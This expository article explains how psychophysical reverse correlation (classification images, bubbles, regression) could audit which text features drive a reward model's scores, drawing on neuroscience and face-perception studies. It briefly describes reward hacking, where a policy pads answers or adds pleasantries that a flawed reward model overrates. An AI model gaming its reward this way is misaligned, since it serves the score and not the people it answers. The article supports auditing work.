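# Psychophysical reverse correlation as a probe of reward model preferences

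## Reward models and the idea of reverse correlation

Psychophysical reverse correlation is a family of methods for finding which features of a stimulus drive an observer's judgements. (Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive.) The experimenter varies a stimulus at random many times, records the response to each version, and then checks which variations went with which responses. Physiologists and psychologists developed these methods to study neurons, ears and eyes, but the methods don't require a living observer.

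A reward model takes in a prompt and a response, such as a question and a chatbot's answer, and returns one number, the score. Developers train it to predict which responses people prefer, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot will tend to produce more of whatever raises the score, so it is important to know what raises it. This is hard to find out by inspecting the model, because the score comes from a neural network that often has billions of parameters and contains no readable list of criteria.

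### From people's choices to a score

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, sort reward models into three families. A discriminative reward model is a language model with a final linear layer that turns its internal state into a number. A generative one is a language model that outputs a verdict, and the probability of that verdict can serve as the score. The third family comes from direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on people's preferences without a separate reward model, so the score is only implicit in the chatbot's own probabilities. Discriminative models, which take in text and output a number, are the simplest of the three and the easiest to experiment on.

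The training data contain no scores. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and that mark is all there is to learn from. To get from marks to scores, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is then

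P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the formula gives high probability to the choices that annotators actually made. In practice this means minimising −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one), averaged over all the pairs. A pair that the network already ranks correctly by two points adds about 0.13 to the sum, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points adds about 2.13, so the mistakes do most of the pulling.

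The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A single score, such as 4.2, therefore has no meaning on its own, and a probe of a reward model has to measure differences in score between responses to the same prompt. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds that the higher-scoring response is preferred by about 2.7.

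Once the reward model exists, it stands in for the annotators, who could never read the enormous number of responses that training a chatbot involves. The language model in training goes by the name of the policy. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Over many rounds the policy climbs towards the highest expected score, which Zang and colleagues write as

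maximise, over policies π, the average of r(x, y) when π produces y in reply to x.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the trained model from drifting too far from the original language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The score is a proxy, and this is its weakness. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately, which is a different goal from producing a good policy. A reward model can agree with annotators on nearly all ordinary pairs and still give a high score to some odd kind of text that no annotator ever saw, and training constantly pushes the policy to find such text. In reward hacking, a policy raises its score through features that do not make the response better for people. One example is a policy that pads its answers because longer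 answers score higher, whether or not the padding helps anyone.

Reward models are usually evaluated by their accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs, but Zang and colleagues object that a model can score very well on these and then do worse when a prompt contains typos or a response is formatted differently. Accuracy also measures only how often the model agrees with people, not which features of the text produced the agreement. Other researchers test individual features that they already suspect affect the scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026), for example, includes a test of whether reward models give higher scores to text in the style of particular language models. With reverse correlation, the experimenter has to decide what to vary but doesn't have to guess beforehand which features matter.

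### Where the method came from

The name "reverse correlation" comes from work on neurons. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, trace the method's entry into neuroscience to a 1968 paper by de Boer and Kuyper on hearing. The experimenter plays white noise, a random signal with equal energy at all frequencies, and records when a neuron fires. The experimenter then averages the stretches of noise that came just before each spike. Features of the noise unrelated to the firing average out, leaving the pattern that tends to make the neuron fire.

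"Reverse" refers only to the direction of the calculation, which goes from each spike back to the noise before it. Working forward from each moment of noise to the response that followed would give the same answer. But a neuron is silent most of the time, and silent moments add zeros to the sum, so starting from the spikes saves a lot of arithmetic. If the neuron works as a linear filter followed by a suitable random spike generator, the average noise before a spike is proportional to the filter, which is why physiologists trusted the result. The average is not proportional to the filter if, for instance, the generator fires every time the signal crosses a threshold.

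Some of the early work did the averaging physically. In 1975 Erich Sutter recorded the position of a moving dot on one tape and the responses of cells in a cat's visual cortex on another, then played both back with a short delay between them. Each spike triggered a camera pointed at the dot, and the photographic film averaged the images.

Psychologists had been working on a similar idea with human listeners. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, begins the story in 1965 with "a frustrated physiological psychology graduate student" who needed a thesis topic. The student's advisers suggested taping a standard experiment, in which a listener hears noise and reports whether it contains a faint tone, and then searching the tapes for features of the noise that had led the listener to report a tone. This failed at first because the tone was so faint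 that the digitized recordings showed no trace of it. The method worked after the student narrowed the noise, switched it on only for the short interval in which a tone might occur, and played the same tape repeatedly to get average ratings.

In 1971 Ahumada and Lovell repeated the exercise with computer-generated sounds, so they knew exactly how much energy each frequency carried on each trial. They fitted a regression of the listeners' average ratings on those energies. The weights differed between trials with a tone and trials without one, and many were negative, meaning that more energy at those frequencies made listeners less inclined to report a tone. A listener who simply passed the sound through one linear filter could not produce this pattern, so the method was useful almost from the start for showing that a simple account of the observer was wrong.

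Vision came later. In a 1996 experiment, Ahumada added noise to a picture of two line segments, and the observer judged whether they lined up or stood one pixel apart. Only the right-hand segment ever moved, so an ideal observer would have ignored the left one. The weights recovered from 1,600 trials covered both. Murray (2011), in *Classification images*, reviews the fifteen years that followed, by the end of which vision researchers were using the technique widely, in work on visual search and perceptual organization among other topics. (A classification image is an estimate of the observer's weights, made by comparing the average noise across different responses.)

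Social psychologists then adopted the method to study mental images. *Visualising mental representations*, by Brinkman, Todorov and Dotsch, describes the aim as making a visible stand-in for what people have in mind, using only their judgements of randomly varying stimuli. *Prejudice Affects Perception of Ethnic Minority Faces*, from the Association for Psychological Science, recounts the best-known example, a 2008 study by Ron Dotsch and colleagues. Participants repeatedly saw two blurry faces side by side and picked the more "Moroccan-looking" one. They did not know that both pictures showed the same face under different distortions. Averaging the distortions in the chosen pictures and laying the average over the original face gave a picture of what the participants thought a typical Moroccan face looked like. A separate group rated the faces built from the choices of more prejudiced participants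 as more criminal-looking, even though nobody had asked those participants about crime.

In a later American study, *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens*, each participant made 400 choices between noisy faces of 512 by 512 pixels. Some participants picked the face that looked more like an immigrant, and others the one that looked more like a citizen born in the United States. The instructions stressed that there were no right answers. Every picture started from the same base, an average of white male faces with neutral expressions. Previous researchers had adjusted this base to match the noise, which would otherwise have barely distorted the face. The final picture is the base plus whatever the choices added, so it can only show features that this noise could produce on this base. The same limit will apply to a base response, the original text from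 which an experimenter makes varied versions.

### A reward model in the observer's chair

The correspondence is easy to set out.

| Role | Face experiment | Reward model experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | a participant | the reward model |
| Stimulus | a base face with random noise | a base response with random changes, under a fixed prompt |
| Judgement | which face fits the category better | the score |
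| Result | the noise that went with being chosen | the changes that went with a higher score |

In one respect, reverse correlation suits reward models better than it suits much of the brain. Ringach and Shapley restrict the technique to neurons whose activity depends on the stimulus, and exclude those involved in memory, decisions or action. A discriminative reward model meets this condition because its score depends only on the text it is given.

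It also gives the same score to the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware. People don't do this. Ahumada's mathematical model of the human observer includes internal noise, a random wobble in the threshold for answering yes, because people classify the same image differently on different occasions. The wobble weakens the result. If it has as much variance as the part of the judgement that comes from the stimulus, the recovered weights shrink to about 71% of their proper size, and the experiment needs roughly twice as many trials to reach the same clarity. A reward model spares the experimenter this cost. On the other hand, scoring the same text twice teaches nothing, and any scatter in the scores must come from the changes to the text. (Some generative reward models are an exception, since they write out a randomly sampled chain of reasoning before the verdict and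 can reach a different verdict each time.)

In a long session of four hundred faces, a human participant may get tired or bored, drift towards new criteria or guess what the experimenter is after. A reward model can score a hundred thousand responses without the earlier ones affecting the later ones, and the only limit is the cost of computing.

Reward models also differ from the participants in most face studies in the form of their answers. A choice between two faces carries at most one bit of information, so 400 choices carry at most 400 bits, which is very little for estimating a picture of 262,144 pixels. A reward model's score shows how much a change mattered as well as its direction. In this respect, the reward model is closer to the listeners in the 1971 study, whose ratings were averaged and analyzed with a regression.

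Finally, an experimenter who has the reward model's parameters can compute gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each number in the input shifts slightly. This isn't possible with human participants. Random variation is still useful for two reasons. First, a company may let outsiders see only the model's scores, which are enough for reverse correlation. Second, a word can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can, so a gradient describes shifts that no real sentence could undergo. This also makes reverse correlation harder to apply to text, since "adding noise" to a paragraph has no obvious meaning until someone decides what to change and what to put in its place.

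### How far researchers have taken it

Literature searches up to early December 2026 found studies that applied reverse correlation to several kinds of trained classifier, but none that applied it by name to a language reward model. The searches may have missed relevant work, especially work that does much the same under another name. Some attribution methods, which assign each part of a model's input a share of the output, also remove words at random and fit weights to the results.

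*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) applied classification images to image-recognition networks. Later work used both additive noise and bubbles, a variant that shows only randomly chosen parts of a stimulus, on classifiers of handwritten digits, speech versus music, and sleep stages from physiological recordings. The recovered features were easy to interpret, and the method was competitive with established ways of explaining image networks. These results are encouraging, but one cannot add noise directly to a chatbot's answer as one can to a digit image or a sound recording, which are arrays of numbers.

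Researchers have come close to applying reverse correlation to language models in two ways. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) applied to language models a sampling method that psychologists use to map people's mental categories. Each new stimulus in that method depends on the previous answer, whereas reverse correlation draws stimuli at random, independently of earlier answers. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) explicitly uses psychophysics to study emotion in language models.

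*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), a closely related study, compares the scores that different reward models give to single tokens (words or fragments of words) offered as answers to prompts about the "greatest", "best" or "worst" thing. Tokens with positive sentiment tended to score higher under the positive prompts and lower under the negative one. Like reverse correlation, the experiment recovers a feature that drives the score, but it uses answers one token long, so nothing else in the response can add to a word's effect or cancel it.

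## How classification images recover an observer's weights

We can learn about an observer by averaging noise only if we assume something about how the observer turns a stimulus into an answer. The usual assumption is that the observer is linear, meaning it adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a cut-off. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, call this a useful first approximation to human performance and use it to compare what different kinds of reverse correlation can recover.

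### The linear observer

Suppose that each trial shows one of two pictures, X or Y, with random noise on top, and the observer has to say which picture it was. A linear observer does this in four steps:

1. Multiply the brightness of each pixel by a weight. The full set of weights is the template, T.
2. Add up the products.
3. Add internal noise, Z, a random number that has nothing to do with the picture.
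4. Answer "X" if the total reaches a criterion, a, and "Y" if it doesn't.

Write I for the picture, N for the noise on top of it, and a dot for multiplying pixel by pixel and adding up. Then the total is

s = (I + N) · T + Z, and the answer is "X" when s ≥ a.

A positive weight means that brightness at that pixel makes the observer more likely to answer "X", a negative weight makes "Y" more likely, and a weight of zero means the observer ignores the pixel. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from pixel to pixel, the best possible template is the difference between the two pictures. Researchers measure the observer's template because real observers often use a different one.

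The experimenter sorts the trials into four classes, according to which picture appeared and which answer came back. Let N_XY be the average noise over all trials where the picture was X and the answer was "Y", and likewise for the other three. The classification image is

C = (N_XX + N_YX) − (N_XY + N_YY),

or the noise that went with "X" answers minus the noise that went with "Y" answers. The pictures themselves don't enter the averages. For a linear observer the expected value of C is kT, where k is a constant, a result that Murray and Gold take from earlier work. The experiment doesn't reveal the absolute size of the weights, but it does reveal their signs and their sizes relative to one another, and that is a complete description of how a linear observer combines the parts of a stimulus.

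### Why the averaging works

Suppose an observer uses only two pixels, with weights 2 and 1. If the noise raises the first pixel by one unit and lowers the second by two, the weighted sum doesn't change, so neither does the answer. In Gaussian noise, the amount in one direction is independent of the amount in any perpendicular direction. Noise in the direction that doesn't affect the answer is therefore unrelated to the answer, and averages out to zero in all four classes. The average noise that remains lies along the template, in the ratio 2 to 1. With a million pixels, still only one direction affects the answer, and the noise in all perpendicular directions averages out.

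Internal noise makes the answers depend less on the picture, which shrinks k without changing the ratios. Response bias, a tendency to prefer one answer, likewise changes only k.

Mistakes are especially informative. Over all the trials with picture X, the noise averages zero. If the observer gets 75% of those trials right, the average noise on the other 25% must be three times as strong and in the opposite direction for the two groups to cancel. A wrong answer usually means that the noise looked much like the other picture. Experimenters make these tasks hard partly to get more of these errors.

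### From a yes or no to a score

A reward model returns a number, so there are no answers to sort into classes. The natural replacement is a covariance. For each noise value n_i, multiply it by the amount by which the score r was above or below its average, and then average these products over all trials:

c_i = average of n_i × (r − average r).

The value c_i is positive when the noise tends to come with high scores and near zero when the noise is unrelated to the score. If the score is a weighted sum and the noise values are independent with variance σ², then c_i equals σ² times the weight. Dividing by σ² gives the weight in points of score, with no unknown scale factor.

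This generalizes the earlier calculation. If the answer "X" is coded as +1 and "Y" as −1, and p is the share of "X" answers, the covariance equals 2p(1 − p) times the difference between the average noise on "X" trials and the average noise on "Y" trials, so the two maps have the same shape.

Of course, no modern reward model computes a weighted sum of its input. What does the covariance measure when the observer isn't linear? For Gaussian noise there is an exact answer, Stein's lemma, and the proof is short. Start with a single noise value n and a score r(n) that depends on it smoothly. The Gaussian density is

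p(n) = exp(−n²/2σ²) / √(2πσ²),

and its slope is p′(n) = −(n/σ²) p(n), which rearranges to n p(n) = −σ² p′(n). Substitute this into the average of n times the score:

∫ n r(n) p(n) dn = −σ² ∫ r(n) p′(n) dn = σ² ∫ r′(n) p(n) dn.

The second equality is integration by parts. The boundary term vanishes because the tails of a Gaussian shrink much faster than any ordinary score could grow. The noise has mean zero, so the left-hand side is the covariance, and the right-hand side is σ² times the average slope of the score. With many independent noise values, the same argument applies to each in turn:

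covariance of n_i and r = σ² × average of ∂r/∂n_i.

For a nonlinear observer, the classification image is the average gradient over all the noisy stimuli in the experiment. Some attribution methods compute almost the same thing directly from a network's gradients. If the noise values are correlated, each covariance becomes a mixture of several average slopes. *Features and dimensions* (Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck, 2005) uses this more general version to analyse a neuron in the fly's visual system.

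### What the average gradient hides

Slopes that are all nonzero can still average to zero if the positive and negative ones cancel. Dehghani (2026) demonstrates this in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* with 120,000 simulated stimuli. One artificial neuron responded more strongly the better the stimulus matched its filter, and the average stimulus before a spike had a correlation of 0.990 with that filter. A second neuron responded to the square of the match, so a stimulus and its exact opposite drove it equally. These opposites cancelled in the average, and the correlation fell to 0.061 even though the second neuron was just as selective as the first.

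A reward model could behave like the second neuron. If its scores peak at answers of 200 words and fall off equally on either side, and an experimenter varies the length symmetrically around 200, the covariance between length and score will be zero. A careless reader will then conclude that length doesn't affect the model's scores.

The same cancellation happens when one feature reverses the effect of another. If the score is the product n₁ × n₂, its slope with respect to n₁ is n₂, which is positive half the time and negative half the time, so each feature appears to have no effect even though the two together completely determine the score.

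A milder problem is that the average slope depends on how much noise the experimenter uses, so a weight measured from a nonlinear observer depends on both the observer and the range of stimuli. Suppose the score follows a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the noise is centered on its midpoint. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an average slope of about 0.40. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 gives about 0.13 for the same observer, because most of the stimuli land on the flat parts of the curve.

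One remedy is to look at pairs of noise values. Applying Stein's lemma twice gives

average of n_i n_j × (r − average r) = σ⁴ × average of ∂²r/∂n_i∂n_j,

so the products of noise values reveal the average curvature of the score, including the part where one feature changes the effect of another. With a calculation of this kind, Dehghani recovered the second neuron's filter with a correlation of 0.989. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck get something more out of it. If the observer uses only K directions in the space of stimuli, the resulting table of curvatures can have at most K nonzero eigenvalues (numbers that measure how much the table stretches space along its own special directions). Counting them indicates how many separate features the observer is using, before anyone has guessed what the features are. The price is the size of the table. An experiment that varies 200 things has 200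 average slopes to estimate, and 19,900 pairs.

Transforming the noise before the analysis is simpler and works well, but only if the experimenter already suspects what kind of nonlinearity is involved. In *Forgetting in visual working memory*, observers judged whether a test pattern was similar to one they had memorised. A change in either direction makes a pattern look different, so the researchers squared the noise before relating it to the observers' answers. For the reward model that favours 200-word responses, the equivalent is to replace length with the squared distance from 200 words.

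### A toy reward model

Text brings in another difficulty, because a phrase is either in a response or not. What "noise" should mean for text is a large question, but a toy example with on/off features is enough to show what changes. Suppose that a reward model looks at four things and adds up their weights:

- the answer is correct: 2 points
- the response contains a list: 1 point
- the response contains a hedge, such as "I may be wrong": 0 points
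- the response ends with "Hope this helps!": 3 points

This is a bad reward model because it gives a pleasantry more weight than the truth. An experimenter who sees only the scores can discover this by having the model score all 16 possible responses. Each feature is present in half of them, independently of the others. For each feature, the experimenter subtracts the mean score without it from the mean score with it. The differences are 2, 1, 0 and 3, which are exactly the weights.

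When the features are independent, the difference in mean score between responses with and without a feature equals the average change in score from switching that feature on, taken over all settings of the others. Statisticians call this average the feature's main effect. The equality holds for any reward model, however nonlinear, and requires neither Gaussian noise nor gradients.

Now suppose the experimenter learns only whether the score was above 2.5. A response with the closing phrase always passes, and one without it passes only if it has a correct answer and a list. The correct answer and the list therefore each change the result in only one of the four combinations of the other two features. Both have a measured effect of 0.25, although one has twice the weight of the other. Other cut-offs distort the measured effects in different ways.

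| What the experimenter records | Correct answer | List | Hedge | "Hope this helps!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| whether the score is above 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| whether the score is above 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| whether the score is above 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

With a cut-off of 1.5, the list seems to have no effect, and the closing phrase seems to count exactly as much as a correct answer. More data wouldn't help, since these figures already cover every possible response.

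The earlier result that yes/no answers are enough to recover a template assumes Gaussian noise. On/off features lack the property that made the blind directions average out, so a cut-off can change the ratios between the weights as well as their overall size. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* describes a related failure in experiments on neurons. When the stimuli are not Gaussian and the response is not linear, the standard correction for correlated stimuli gives the wrong filter, even with infinite data.

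Varying the cut-off would help. If it varied randomly from trial to trial, uniformly between 0 and 6, the chance of passing would be the score divided by 6, and the differences would be 2/6, 1/6, 0 and 3/6, which are in the right ratios again. Human observers' cut-offs naturally vary somewhat in this way, but a reward model's does not, so an experimenter who can get only pass/fail verdicts from one would do well to vary the cut-off deliberately, if the system allows it. If the score itself is available, the experimenter should use that instead.

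Even with the full score, the experimenter can miss an interaction between features. Suppose the toy model is changed so that a hedge adds 1 point when the answer is wrong and subtracts 1 point when it is right. The measured effect of the hedge is still 0, because the two cases cancel. The measured effect of a correct answer drops from 2 to 1, the average of 2 points without a hedge and 0 with one. To measure the interaction, the experimenter has to compare all four combinations of hedge and correctness.

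### Why regression replaced averaging

In the toy experiment, each feature appeared independently of the others, but in real responses features are often correlated. Suppose that half of all responses have a list, and that "Hope this helps!" closes 80% of the responses with a list and 20% of those without one. Responses with a list will then score 2.8 points higher on average. One point comes from the list itself, and the other 1.8 come from the closing phrase being more common in responses with a list.

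Linear regression deals with this by estimating all the weights at once, and in this example it returns 1 for the list and 3 for the phrase. Borji and Lin explain in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* that correcting the average stimulus for correlations within the stimuli gives the same answer as a least-squares regression of the responses on the stimuli. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* applies such a correction to visual noise by multiplying each noise field by the inverse of the noise covariance before averaging. The estimate is unbiased if the observer is linear. Otherwise it is distorted by an amount that depends on how nonlinear the observer is.

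For yes/no answers, researchers now often fit a generalized linear model, which is a weighted sum passed through a curve that turns it into a probability:

probability of answering "X" = F(noise · β + a term for the picture shown).

Here β is the classification image, and F is an S-shaped curve such as the sigmoid. The Bradley–Terry formula, which developers use to train reward models, has the same structure but uses the difference between two scores instead of the weighted sum. If an experimenter can see only which of two responses a reward model prefers, this regression is the natural one to run on the differences between the responses.

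Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013), in *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, credit Knoblauch and Maloney with bringing this approach to classification images, and their own experiment illustrates why researchers adopted it. Three listeners, including two members of the team, each identified 10,000 noisy recordings as "aba" or "ada". The team kept adjusting the loudness of the speech relative to the noise so that about 75% of the answers were right. They then described the noise in each recording by its power in 1,380 small patches of time and frequency. Power can't be negative, so its distribution isn't Gaussian, and the classic theory of averaging doesn't cover it. A generalized linear model doesn't require the noise to follow any particular distribution.

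The other problem was the number of weights. With 1,380 of them, both regression and simple averaging will fit accidents of the particular noise that the listener heard. The researchers therefore added a smoothness prior, a penalty that grows when neighbouring patches have very different weights. Too weak a penalty leaves the map speckled and too strong a penalty flattens it completely, so they fitted the model on nine tenths of the trials with different penalty strengths and kept the one that best predicted the answers on the remaining tenth. The prior also reduces the number of trials needed, because each patch's weight is estimated partly from its neighbours' data.

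The maps showed that listeners relied on the second formant, a band of resonance in the voice, around the moment where the two words diverge. More surprisingly, they also gave weight to the first "a", although it was the same recording in both words. They seem to have judged the consonant by comparing it with the vowel before it. A computer program that used the best linear template for the task produced a very different map. Varnet and colleagues compare their result with Ahumada's experiment on line segments, in which people gave weight to the segment that never moved.

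Murray lists both generalized linear models and priors among the key developments in the field. A smoothness prior makes sense for sound and pictures, where neighbouring patches usually belong to the same thing. It may suit text less well, because "not" can matter enormously in a sentence while the words on either side of it hardly matter. A prior that expects most weights to be zero, which Varnet and colleagues mention as an alternative, is probably better for a reward model.

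### Classification images of machines

Machine classifiers had already served as observers in several experiments, and the results give some idea of what to expect from a reward model. Borji and Lin trained small networks to tell apart two handwritten digits (1 and 7, or 5 and 6), then showed them digits mixed with noise. They used the same formula as Murray and Gold with the sign reversed, and ran about 10 million trials, far more than a human could complete. The resulting maps showed the strokes that distinguish the digits. They grew fainter as the share of noise increased, but were still recognisable when the images contained only noise.

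In another experiment, Borji and Lin fed a million images of pure noise to a network that recognised all ten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and averaged the images that it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise by eye. The network classified most of the noise images as an 8, but it classified the average of those images as a 2. Weighting each image by the network's confidence made little difference to the averages. This suggests that little is lost when an observer gives only yes/no answers, at least when the noise is spread over many pixels and there are millions of trials.

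Borji and Lin tested how much of the network's knowledge such maps contain by using the maps as a classifier, assigning each real digit to the map it matched best. This was right 25.8% of the time, which is better than the 10% expected from guessing but far below the network's accuracy. Maps from a logistic regression, a much simpler classifier that does compute weighted sums, were right 47.6% of the time, even though they didn't look like digits at all. A map that makes sense to a human reader is therefore not necessarily the more accurate one, and the same caution applies when the output is a list of words that a reward model seems to like.

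The method worked poorly on photographs. Borji and Lin gave a million random images to a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and the network put none of them in 564 of the categories. The resulting maps classified 0.18% of real photographs correctly, against 0.1% for guessing. Accuracy was this low even though the random images were built from patterns found in real pictures. On handwritten digits, noise built in a similar way had raised the maps' accuracy from 25.8% to 35.5%. Random variation is informative only if it changes the observer's answer, and a reward model might give nearly all random strings of words the same low score.

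The later experiments on digits, speech versus music and sleep stages each used a different kind of classifier. The sleep-stage classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Its output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, but reverse correlation needs only inputs and outputs. The researchers added noise to the classifiers' training examples when those were available and generated noisy samples from scratch when they weren't.

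## How the bubbles method works and what it misses

Making a classification image requires adding noise to the stimulus, and it isn't clear what that means for text. Covering part of the stimulus is simpler, for example by hiding most of a photograph or deleting half the sentences of an answer. The bubbles method, which Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns developed at the University of Glasgow around 2000, takes this approach. They covered a picture of a face with a grey mask, opened soft-edged round windows, called bubbles, at random places in the mask, and asked people to categorise the face from what they could see.

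Over hundreds of trials, every region of the face is visible many times, in random company. For each region the experimenter calculates

share correct = correct trials with the region visible / all trials with the region visible.

Suppose a participant is right on 75% of trials overall. If a region makes no difference, the participant will also be right on about 75% of the trials where it is visible. If the left eye was visible on 200 trials and the participant got 170 of them right, that is 85%, so seeing the left eye helps. The experimenter keeps overall accuracy near 75% by opening more windows when the participant struggles and fewer when the task gets easy, because if the participant were always right, accuracy would be 100% for every region and the map would be blank.

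### Faces seen through holes

Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, showed 45 students the same pictures but divided the students among three tasks. The pictures showed ten people, five men and five women, each with a neutral and a happy expression. All the students first learned the ten people's names. Then 15 named each face, 15 said whether it was male or female, and 15 said whether it was expressive. Each student did 1,000 trials, but the researchers analysed only the last 500, when the students were familiar with the faces and the procedure.

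The researchers split each picture into six layers, from coarse blurs to fine detail. They left the coarsest layer visible as a background and covered each of the other five with its own mask with holes in it, to find out which level of detail people used as well as which part of the face.

To reach 75% correct, students needed an average of 33 bubbles to name the face, 20 to judge its gender and 15 to judge whether it was expressive. A guess is right half the time for gender and expression but only a tenth of the time for the ten names, so these numbers don't purely measure how much of a face each task requires. The maps are more informative, and show that students who named faces used both eyes and the mouth at every level of detail, and also the chin. For gender, they relied on the eye on the left side of the picture and ignored the fine detail of the mouth. For expression, they used the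 mouth and neglected both eyes. The pictures were identical in all three tasks, so the differences must come from the task.

The bubbles method needs many trials, which limits its use with people but is little obstacle with a reward model. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Kashef Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) collected about 36,000 human trials to map just 40 photographs of objects, and consider the method impractical for large studies of people.

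### Bubbles on a chatbot's answer

A reward model gives scores rather than right or wrong answers, but the calculation hardly changes. If a correct trial counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a region's share correct is the average result over the trials where that region is visible. The experimenter can average the model's scores instead. Researchers have already used bubbles on judgements that have no correct answer. *The dual nature of the human face* describes an experiment that used 300 computer-generated faces to look for the regions that make a face seem more trustworthy or more dominant.

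For text, the procedure could go like this:

1. Take a base response and divide it into sentences.
2. Flip a coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep it.
3. Have the reward model score what is left, under the original prompt.
4. Repeat many times. For each sentence, subtract the average score without it from the average score with it.

The result is each sentence's main effect. The experimenter doesn't need to hold accuracy at 75%, because a score isn't capped at "correct". A ten-sentence response has only 1,024 possible versions, so an experimenter could score all of them instead of a random sample.

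Something very similar already exists for another purpose. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, divide a response into tokens, phrases or sentences and have the reward model score different subsets, with empty spaces where the missing pieces were. They want to tell the policy during training which parts of its response earned the reward, so they use the results as a training signal and not as a description of the reward model's preferences. They also warn that scoring an incomplete text "requires careful consideration". Ideally, they write, one would keep the visible pieces fixed, have the policy fill in the rest, and take the expected score. They use blanks because that is more practical. (What a reward model makes of such fragments is a question about the choice of units and replacements, and comes up again with the design of text experiments.)

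### What a bubbles image recovers

For several years nobody had worked out what a bubbles image measures, even for a simple observer. Murray and Gold did this for the linear observer. Let the two possible pictures be I_X and I_Y, the template T, and the shape of one bubble b. If the observer doesn't favour either answer, and the observer's weighted total varies equally for both pictures, the expected bubbles image is approximately

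B = u + v · b ∗ b ∗ (T ∘ (I_X − I_Y)).

Here ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel, ∗ means blurring, and u and v are constants that depend on factors such as the observer's accuracy and internal noise. In words, a bubbles image is the template multiplied by the difference between the two pictures, then blurred twice by the bubble.

The proof first considers a screen of random dots with no picture. If no single pixel has much influence on the answer, averaging the dot patterns from all trials answered "X" recovers the template, just as averaging Gaussian noise does.

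When picture X is behind the mask, opening a window at a pixel adds that pixel's weight times the picture's brightness there. The observer therefore reacts to the pattern of windows as though the template were T ∘ I_X, blurred once because every random dot opens a whole bubble. When picture Y is behind the mask, the correct answer is "Y" and the sign flips. Adding up the correct trials of both kinds leaves T ∘ (I_X − I_Y). The second blur appears because the experimenter averages the bubble-wide windows rather than the dots at their centres.

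Suppose three pixels have weights 2, 1 and 3, and there is no blurring. The first is one unit brighter in picture X, the second is one unit brighter in picture Y, and the third is the same in both. Multiplying each weight by the brightness difference, X minus Y, gives 2, −1 and 0. In the bubbles image, the first pixel stands out as helpful. The second falls below the baseline because its weight pushes the observer towards the wrong answer. The third has the largest weight but doesn't show up, because revealing it doesn't affect how likely the observer is to answer correctly. A classification image would recover all three weights, up to a common scale. The bubbles image can also be calculated from the classification image using the formula, but the reverse calculation fails wherever the two pictures are the same.

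Gosselin and Schyns called the features in the observer's template *represented* information, the features that objectively distinguish the pictures *available* information, and the features that help the observer answer correctly *potent* information. They suggested that potent information is what the other two have in common. In the face study, a computer program that matched the visible fragments to stored pictures used regions that overlapped only partly with those the students used, so much of the available information was not potent for people. Murray and Gold's formula makes the idea exact for a linear observer by multiplying the represented and available information.

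The rule can fail for other observers. In the line-alignment task from the history of classification images, one segment never moves, so it carries no available information by itself. But an observer may need to see that segment to judge where the other one is. The fixed segment would then appear in a bubbles image as potent information, even though it isn't available information.

Gosselin and Schyns published a reply, "No troubles with bubbles", and Murray and Gold (2004) address its arguments one at a time in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*. "No troubles with bubbles" accepts the formula but proposes a way around it, which is to remove the blurring by making each bubble a single pixel, then divide the bubbles image by the difference between the pictures to recover the template. This works where the difference is large. Where it is zero, the division is undefined, and where it is close to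 zero, the division magnifies statistical error, so that a difference of 0.01 multiplies the error by 100. This matters if observers ever use places where the pictures are the same. Murray and Gold clearly have the stronger argument on this point, because they list several experiments in which observers do. People use irrelevant landmarks, locations they have been told to ignore, and the moments before and after a brief stimulus.

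The same problem is worse for a reward model because there is only one base response behind the mask and no second response to subtract. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the measured effect of each feature is its weight multiplied by how much of it the base response contains. The method therefore measures no effect for a feature the base response lacks, even if that feature has a large weight.

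The toy reward model from the previous section gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a list, 0 for a hedge and 3 for the closing phrase "Hope this helps!". Suppose the base response has a correct answer, a list and a hedge, each in its own piece of text, but no closing phrase. With each piece either present or absent, there are eight versions to score. Those with the correct answer average 2.5 points and those without it average 0.5, so its estimated weight is 2. The same calculation gives 1 for the list and 0 for the hedge. These weights are correct, but scoring the eight versions repeatedly would never reveal the feature with the largest weight, because none of them contain the closing phrase. A policy in training could still add it.

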